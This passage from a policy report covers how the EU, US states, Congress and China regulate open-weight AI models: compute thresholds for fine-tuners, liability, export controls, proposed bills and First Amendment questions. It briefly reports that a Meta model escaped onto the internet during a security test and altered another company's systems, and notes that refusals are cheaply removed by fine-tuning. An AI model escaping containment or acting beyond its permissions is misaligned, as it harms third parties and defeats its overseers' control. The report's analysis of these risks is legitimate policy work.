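and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. A firm then fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, equal to 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is about 1/500,000 of the threshold. With LoRA the figure would be lower still, because the software does not have to calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost $2.2 million at the $0.44 per million tokens that Thinking Machines charges for training an 8-billion-weight Qwen model.

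If the firm does not know how much computing the developer used and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The firm in the example would still be about 70,000 times below the lower threshold.

A company that modifies a model heavily enough to cross the threshold is responsible only for its changes. It has to document them, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original model already had systemic risk, however, the company takes on the full duties for systemic risk and has to notify the Commission. Few modifications come close to the threshold today, and the Commission describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

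A firm that fine-tunes a closed model through an API may not count as its modifier. The Commission would look at who controls the weights, and with API fine-tuning that is usually the original developer.

The one-third test suits small businesses. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that firms making a small modification should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations. The test measures danger less well, because removing a model's refusals takes very little training. Someone who did this to Ergo and published the result would use millions of times less compute than the threshold. The test is only indicative, and the Commission could still argue that removing safeguards significantly changes systemic risk. But the people who publish such versions are often anonymous, and a duty to notify the AI Office would not deter them.

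In practice, this leaves the original developer to account for modifications that use little compute. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications would change the risk, which implies that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer that assesses the systemic risk of an open-weight model should therefore test it with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

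### What a small firm owes because of its use

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, meaning the products and tools that people build around models. The duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. A recruitment agency with 20 employees that fine-tunes a small open model to rank job applications would fall far short of counting as a model provider, but the Act classes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The Act exempts many systems released under open-source licences, but not high-risk ones, so the model's licence would not exempt the agency's tool.

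The agency built the tool for its own use, so it is both the tool's provider and its "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. As provider, it has to manage the tool's risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, test accuracy and security, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. It must also keep automatic records, assess its own compliance and register the tool in an EU database. As deployer, it has to assign a competent person to oversee the tool, keep the records for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI in decisions about them. If the agency bought a finished tool from a software company, most of the provider's duties would fall on the seller.

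These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Tools already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Moving to a new base model, which the agency would want to do every year or two, would probably count as such a change.

The agency will need information about the model it started from. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model inside it must agree in writing on the information and help the supplier will give. The European Parliament and Council exempted suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. Written agreements seem impractical for a model that thousands of firms have downloaded without contacting the developer. Amazon says it did not design or test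 Ergo for high-risk uses, so a small firm would benefit from choosing a base model whose developer is willing to answer questions.

The Omnibus lets firms with fewer than 250 employees that also meet the EU's financial limits use a shorter form for technical documentation. These firms also get priority in the AI Office's "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting for trying out new systems, and those with no partner or linked companies can run a simpler quality management system. Employers must still take measures to support staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of knowledge.

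Maximum fines are also lower for small and medium-sized firms. For breaking the high-risk rules, their cap is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, while for larger firms it is whichever is higher. The agency, with a turnover of €2 million, could be fined at most €60,000. None of these reliefs removes the duties to test the tool and to have someone oversee it, which are the costly duties and the ones that protect applicants.

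A firm that runs a customer chatbot has much lighter duties. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that from 2 August 2026 chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI. The shop with 500 messages a day could do this with one line at the top of the chat window. Systems that generate text, images, sound or video must also mark their output in a form that software can detect. Those already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A shop that runs its own open model may have to add these marks itself, whereas the supplier of a finished chatbot would normally include them.

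Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if users can readily get such images from them without "significant technical modification" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Whether a few minutes of fine-tuning counts as a significant modification will matter a great deal to developers of open image models. The Omnibus says only that the corrections a provider is expected to make depend partly on how it released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example.

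How strictly the rules on hiring tools are enforced depends on national authorities. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

Some American rules also regulate how AI is used, whether or not the model is open. New York City requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year and to notify the candidates. Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to disclose its use.

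### California and New York

California came close to enacting a much stricter law. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that these models did not cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

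The dispute over open models was mostly about modified versions. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the modified version. Opponents said no developer could answer for what strangers did with its weights. The bill's defenders could reply that it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

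Both sides had a point. The bill would have protected small modifiers about as well as the EU's test does, since its computing threshold for modified models, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, was 30% of its 10²⁶ threshold for original models. But no safeguard then available reliably survived fine-tuning, so a developer could not have known what reasonable care meant for open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether models were used in risky settings.

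A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on matters such as intended uses when it releases a new model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per breach.

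SB 53 has no exception for open models, but none of its duties prevents their release. Under the law, making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it. The plan's provisions on protecting weights from theft cover only unreleased weights, which avoids the EU rules' awkward fit with open models. A small firm that fine-tunes a model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not become a developer under the law, because it would have to use more than that many operations itself.

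Ergo would have to be trained on about 300 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, so the state's law probably covers fewer open models than the EU's. A developer just above the threshold has only the lighter duties if its revenue is less than $500 million. A start-up could therefore have lighter duties than a large company even if its model is as dangerous, since marginal risk does not depend on the developer's revenue.

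New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban. The amendments also brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

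### Who answers when a modified model does harm

Developers and firms that comply with these laws may still be liable if someone gets hurt. Suppose the shop's fine-tuned chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure her. She could have a claim against the shop, the hosting company or the developer of the base model. A licence that disclaims all warranties may protect the developer from claims by the shop, but it does not bind the customer, who never agreed to it.

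The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This exemption protects a hobbyist, but perhaps not a company that publishes weights to win customers for its cloud service.

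Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes liable as its manufacturer, unless the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. An engineer can often tell which part of a machine failed, but fine-tuning changes how the whole model behaves, so the model's answers from before and after may be the best evidence. If the base model already gave the dangerous advice, a shop that fine-tuned it has a defence and may have a claim against the developer. This is much easier to prove if the shop tested both versions and kept the results.

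American states mostly rely on older rules about negligence and defective products, and courts have little precedent on published weights. A developer's liability for a modified model depends largely on whether it could have foreseen what the modifier did. Researchers have documented the removal of refusals since 2023, so a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. A firm that weakens a model's refusals by training it on harmless data would have the same difficulty. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

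Some people want a safe harbour for developers who publish weights, meaning a rule that protects them from liability if they meet its conditions. The main argument is that these developers bear the risks of a release but collect few of its benefits. Suppose a release would save its users $1 million, earn the developer $100,000 from hosting, and add $200,000 of expected harm. The benefits far exceed the harm, but if the developer has to pay for all the harm, it expects to lose $100,000 and will not publish the weights.

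The argument against immunity is that it also removes a reason to be careful. Suppose filtering the training data would cost the developer $50,000 and reduce the expected harm from $200,000 to $100,000. A developer that had to pay for the harm would gain from filtering, because it would avoid $100,000 in damages. A developer with full immunity would save the $50,000 by not filtering, and the expected harm would stay at $200,000. Only the developer can filter the data, since a modifier receives the model after training.

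A conditional safe harbour could meet both concerns. If the law protected only developers that filtered their training data, this developer would spend $50,000, earn $100,000 and publish a safer model. The conditions are difficult to choose, because filtering works for only some kinds of knowledge and a fixed list of precautions could be out of date within a year. The protection could instead depend on testing a model with its refusals removed and publishing the results, which developers can already do.

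The Manhattan Institute proposes a different kind of safe harbour, from antitrust law. Leading American developers want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats such as model theft. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once these had passed independent risk evaluations. The deal would not protect anyone from lawsuits over harm caused by a model. It might give small businesses a steadier supply of American models, though a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve each release in time.

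If developers were protected, the remaining losses would fall on the people who get hurt or on whoever they can still sue. In the conditional example, those losses are $100,000 of expected harm. Someone who modified a model anonymously is hard to find, and a foreign developer is expensive to take to court. The shop is easy to find and may have insurance, so it has good reason to ask its insurer whether the policy covers a chatbot's advice.

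## Rules that could delay or stop a release

The laws in force in the EU and California mostly let a developer publish a model's weights once it has assessed and documented the model. A government that considers a model too dangerous to publish needs a stronger power, and has to use it before release because it cannot recall copies afterwards. In 2026 the US government used such a power against closed models and considered another against Chinese open ones, and members of Congress proposed several more.

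### Four instruments

In pre-release testing, the developer or an outside body measures what a model can do. Testing alone cannot stop a release. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, and Moonshot released the weights four days later as planned.

Prior approval, also called licensing, requires a developer to get a regulator's agreement before releasing a model. An export control restricts sending a technology abroad, and under American rules it can also restrict sharing the technology with foreigners in the United States. A ban on use forbids people to run a model and can also forbid websites and cloud companies to supply it.

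| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it acts | What it can do once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | The developer | Before release | Warn users and inform the next decision |
| Prior approval | The developer | Before release | Punish a developer that published without permission |
| Export control | Whoever supplies the technology to foreigners | Before they receive it | Limit supplies of chips and computing power, but not copies already abroad |
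| Ban on use | Users, hosting companies and download sites | At any time | Stop law-abiding firms and large hosts, but not hidden copies |

A regulator can block a closed model at any time by stopping access to it, but blocking an open model means stopping its publication, as dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* points out. The article supports blocking publication only in rare cases. It prefers rules for whoever controls each decision, as with cars, where manufacturers must meet safety standards and drivers must pass a test.

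Mandatory testing becomes prior approval if developers are banned from releasing models that fail, because the regulator that sets the pass mark then decides which models people can download. Without a ban, the test is only a warning. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, says mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail if they are "to have any teeth".

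### From monitoring to export controls

The US government first examined the question at length under President Biden, whose executive order on AI required the NTIA to study models with published weights. In July 2024 the agency advised the government not to restrict them yet (NTIA, 2024). It proposed a permanent programme to collect and evaluate evidence of risks and benefits and act on the results, if necessary by restricting the release of weights.

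CAISI's tests of Chinese models now provide much of the evidence the NTIA wanted. But the government has no published rule for what it will do if a test finds serious risks. A policy of waiting for evidence works only if officials can act between the test and the release. For Kimi K3, they would have had four days to do so.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption, which left most open development outside the controls. The exemption makes some sense, because an export licence is pointless for weights that anyone abroad can already download. But it also meant that developers could escape the control by publishing their weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

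On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement.

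Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide, including American businesses (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models were available again on 1 July.

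OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Developers have good reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary review after seeing a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks.

The June directive took effect quickly because Anthropic controlled every copy of its models. Such an order would stop an American developer from releasing an open model only if it came before publication, and a Chinese developer could ignore it. By December, Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. So less than six months after the US government kept Mythos 5 from foreigners, they could download a model about as good at hacking.

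Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if the government applies them at the right "chokepoints". Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because a developer needs many of them to train a leading model and a government can stop a shipment. Model weights are a poor candidate because, according to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would make developers check who their users are, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

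### The July dispute over Chinese models

Before its weights were available, Kimi K3 set off an argument about banning Chinese models. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Reports said the government might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the US government seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply controlled goods and technology to a company on this list. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for it to obtain American technology, but would not by itself forbid an American shop from downloading Moonshot's Kimi model. The government would need another legal power to forbid the download.

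Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* that on 22 July nearly 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, sent letters to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. The start-ups asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would kill hundreds of American start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI.

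"Hundreds" is a forecast by companies that wanted to keep a cheap supply. Few of the enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway were using an open model in a live product at the time, so most would have lost little. The warning was more plausible for firms that had built their product on a Chinese model, especially in July, before Amazon released Ergo.

NVIDIA organised a second letter, dated 24 July, which began with 32 signatories. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign.

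The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power and shared training data. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, since attackers can breach them and outsiders cannot see their faults.

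The Microsoft-hosted letter favours protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", a standard that suits open-weight models badly. A regulator can wait for a closed model to cause demonstrated harm and then order a correction, but by the time an open model's harm is demonstrated, millions of people may already have copies. A test that demonstrates a dangerous ability before release would avoid this problem. The signatories support rigorous evaluation but do not say what should happen to a model that fails.

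Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It gave two reasons why barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not address its main concerns. First, an authoritarian government could still train a powerful model in secret for its army or police. Second, the people who would use an open model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

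Anthropic asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too.

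Masnick wrote that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. This is overstated for small models, which Anthropic would exempt, but partly fair for the strongest ones. Chinese developers have few advanced chips, so chip controls and curbs on distillation would probably weaken or delay their next models. And if testers first removed an open model's refusals, as they should, it could fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities passed. For the most capable open models, mandatory testing that can delay or stop a release could therefore amount to a ban, even though the rule would treat open and closed models alike.

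### The August review framework

The White House showed its review framework to staff from leading technology companies on 4 August. The framework focused on the cybersecurity risks of the best American models. Three people familiar with the policy, speaking anonymously, said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The government had not published the framework by October, and Conner lists which models it covers as an open question.

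MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to the July campaign. He agrees with the campaigners that banning open models as a category is a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported exclusion, version 1.2 would not be reviewed, even though Meta could not recall the weights after publishing them.

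Excluding open models was easier to defend in August than it is now. They lagged behind the best closed models, and the government could not easily make a Chinese developer submit a model. Start-ups might also have struggled with a 30-day wait. But since Kimi K3.1 Pro's results in December, the argument that open models are less capable has been much weaker, at least for hacking. The difficulty of making Chinese developers submit models is also no reason to exempt Meta or Amazon.

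A review of an open model can test what the model can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The review then measures capabilities that a modifier cannot easily make more dangerous, although later training could still add some knowledge. This is the better answer to the common objection that reviewing open models is no use because people will remove the safeguards anyway. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too, but this is a weak reply because the developer of a closed model can screen the training data and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

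### What the three bills would mean for open weights

Congress had three major AI proposals before it by 4 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. They mention no special treatment of open weights in any of the three, so the effect on open models depends on how the general powers would apply to a release that nobody can undo.

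The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the July version, which sorted developers by computing power, revenue and AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the thresholds. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports and notify the government of incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, roughly five companies, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

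Those thresholds would not cover many open models. The lowest is the same as California's, which Ergo probably does not reach, and a shop that fine-tunes Ergo would remain far below all of them. The regulator could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, which would exempt more developers. The regulator would have 180 days to define when a change to a model counts as "substantial", according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That definition could matter to a well-funded start-up that heavily retrains an open model.

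The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, deals with AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", so its scope is not purely domestic. It would still be difficult to make Moonshot hire an American auditor. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Of the four instruments, prior approval suits open weights best, because the regulator decides while the developer still has the only copies. But if approval required the developer to monitor users and fix faults after release, no developer could publish the weights and comply.

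The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Evaluators who saw an open model months before its release could give defenders time to prepare, whereas an outside test four days before release comes too late for that.

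The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a firm downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and runs it as an agent, and the agent breaks into another company's server. Unlike the developer of a closed model, the open model's developer could not have watched for this behaviour or stopped it, and would want to know whether the firm's fine-tuning ended the developer's liability. If it did not, the risk of liability could discourage developers from publishing open models, even ones that every evaluator had approved.

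The proposal includes an emergency power to stop models that, in Jacobs' words, pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). One order to one company can end all normal access to a closed model, but for an open model the government would have to write to every hosting company it could find, and copies on private machines would keep running.

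That emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open models kept trailing closed ones by about four months, they would match today's best closed models more than a year before the main duties began. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, and Beyer has asked for comments.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. This fills the gap in the company's July statement, which did not specify what should follow a failed test. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s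 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

### China's draft export controls

China could do more than the United States to limit future open models, because its companies publish most of the strong ones. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise. The government allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

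In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Some observers took the call for openness as a firm commitment to open weights, while Webster reads the speech as a sign of an unresolved tension. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investment and perhaps customers for their cloud services. They also challenge American developers' high prices, which may appeal to a government that resents American chip controls.

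Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases. The Chinese government already checks identities and monitors the platforms that reach large numbers of people, so someone with a private model would still struggle to organise a revolt unnoticed. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to end the releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro makes that threat more pressing, since anyone can use it against a Chinese company's network as easily as against an American one.

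On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. This is nearly the reverse of the American directive in June, which cut off access to models on Anthropic's own computers.

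The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The weights of Kimi K3 should therefore stay outside the controls. A future model on the list could still need permission, and officials could treat that step as a formality or use it for a real safety review. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft has not ended major releases, as Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after it came out.

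### A ban and a ten-person firm

A ban on using Chinese models would be hardest to apply to a firm that already has one. Suppose Congress or the Commerce Department bans American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. A ten-person American company that sells invoice-checking software may already have fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 examples and be running it on a computer in its office.

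The government would have trouble finding the firm, because the model sends nothing to Alibaba or anyone else and no cloud company sees the traffic. Hugging Face may have a record of the download, but it does not show whether the firm still uses the file. Officials would have to rely on a tip from an employee, an inspection, or a lawsuit that revealed the firm's software.

Customers and investors could help enforce the ban. A bank might require a written promise that the software it buys contains no Chinese model, and an honest firm that used one would then have to switch. But a firm could still break the ban by accident if it started from a model that somebody else had built on Qwen and the model's page did not mention this. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much retraining it takes before a Chinese model no longer counts as Chinese.

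MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous open models could be enforced through intermediaries. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He says a ban would not catch everyone, just as laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material do not, but that driving a model underground makes it much less attractive to ordinary users.

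This is a good argument for very large models, which few people can run without a data centre, but not for the invoice firm's small model, which needs no intermediary. Foreign hosts are another gap, which MacCarthy would close through cooperation with China. He also proposes that foreign and domestic models alike must pass safety checks to gain access to the American market. This would ban any model that failed, whereas the idea reported in July was to ban models from one country.

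A ban on a supplier affects existing customers much more if its product needs updates. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans and from updating the copies they had. It did not penalise customers who kept using the software, and it hardly needed to, because antivirus software soon stops being useful without updates. The invoice model needs no updates from Alibaba, so it could work for years after a similar ban.

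The ban would remove little danger in this case. The firm is not planning a cyberattack, and a criminal who was planning one would not obey the ban. The model runs in the office, so the firm's invoices do not go to China. A more serious possibility is that the developer planted a flaw in the weights. But the model only needs to read invoices and fill in fields, so the firm can limit the damage by giving it no access to payments or the internet.

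The loss would be moderate if another model of the same size worked as well. The firm would keep its 1,000 examples, and retraining on them would cost a few dollars. At the shop's rate for staff time, 40 hours of testing and adjustment would cost $1,200. If the firm handled 500 invoices a day, one extra mistake in every hundred would cost about $2,700 a year.

A start-up that relied on the best Chinese model would lose more. By Raschka's measure, switching from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo would set it back nearly three months of progress. It could switch to a closed model instead, but would then depend on a supplier that might raise prices or withdraw the model.

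The ban would not keep Kimi from attackers, because the weights are already on computers around the world. If it did, these losses might be worth accepting. A narrower rule could keep Chinese models out of power stations and weapons systems, where a hidden flaw could do great damage, without restricting the invoice firm.

### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. If weights count as speech, requiring a licence to publish them looks like a prior restraint.

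Encryption software raised a similar question in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel treated source code as expression and struck down a licensing rule for exporting it, though the court later withdrew the opinion. Programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights this way. For this reason, Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine.

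An article in Lawfare defends the opposite view. It argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because developers build them from human writing and they produce more writing. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. The article accepts that some regulation could meet this standard.

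Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It does not treat a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle as a message from anyone at OpenAI, but it accepts that a law about weights or outputs could sometimes be unconstitutional. For example, a law against models that criticise the president would target ideas, while a law against models that can hack into a power station would target what the software does.

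In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that computer code was speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than any ideas it expressed. A court might uphold limits on releasing dangerous models for the same reason, even if it treated model weights as speech.

A release can also include a paper and code as well as weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They still class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. A regulator could try to avoid part of this First Amendment problem by letting the developer publish its paper and code while the regulator reviewed the weights.

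Moonshot, a Chinese company operating outside the United States, has no First Amendment rights, but its American users may have a right to receive what it publishes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights were speech, the invoice firm could cite that case to challenge a ban on downloading them.

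### What a fair licensing system would need

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after years of work. The protections would also help developers, even if weights turned out not to be speech.

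Rules that delay or stop a release could follow the law on film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court and prove its case, and that the court must rule promptly. In other cases, courts have required clear standards so that an official cannot refuse a licence because he dislikes the applicant.

An AI regulator could follow these rules by publishing its tests and the results that would block a release. It would have to assess a model's dangerous abilities and ignore its political opinions. It would also have to give written reasons for its decisions and let a judge examine sensitive evidence in private. If the rules applied only above a threshold of capability or computing power, the ten-person firm would not need permission to share a model it had fine-tuned for invoices.

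The review framework of August 2026 meets few of these conditions, because outsiders have not seen its criteria. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers protected expression. A developer that fears an unexplained order may train its model to avoid subjects that annoy officials, and nobody could prove why.

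The hardest choice is what should happen if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic approval could let a dangerous model out permanently if the regulator has too few staff to test it in time, while automatic refusal would let the regulator stop any model by doing nothing. Congress could allow 30 days for testing and let only a judge extend that period, based on evidence about the particular model. The regulator would then need enough staff to test the model in a month, and the developer could plan around a date.

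## How regulation changes a developer's decision to release

No law requires a developer to publish a model's weights. A company that finds the rules for open models too costly can keep the weights private and sell access through an API, so a rule meant to make releases safer may just reduce their number. Whether it does depends largely on why the company wanted to publish.

### Why companies give weights away

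Most companies that publish weights hope to earn money from something else. NVIDIA sells chips, and a good open model gives more firms a reason to buy or rent them. NVIDIA also funds other publishers. According to the website State of AI, it was among the backers of Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open American models. Amazon and Alibaba sell cloud computing, and Webster suggests that people who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may send more business to China's cloud companies.

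An article in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidised telecom equipment that first brought Chinese suppliers into foreign networks. The comparison only partly holds, because a phone company cannot easily replace its network, while a firm can move a downloaded Qwen model from a Chinese host to an American one without changing the model.

Publicity from an open release also has financial value. Other Chinese start-ups saw from DeepSeek's sudden fame in 2025 that releasing a model openly can attract investors and staff. Outsiders find faults in a published model and share ways to fine-tune it, and the developer can use this work in the next version. A free model also limits what rivals can charge for a similar one, which helps a company that doesn't depend on charging for models. Meta said in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

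A developer that releases a model's weights gives up some API revenue, because other companies can host the model and charge less. But it loses only the customers it could have served. Webster points out that Chinese developers have too few chips to meet demand and train their next models at the same time. Moonshot could not meet demand for Kimi K3, so it had less to lose from letting others host it. Moonshot and Amazon also limit the loss with licences that require large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

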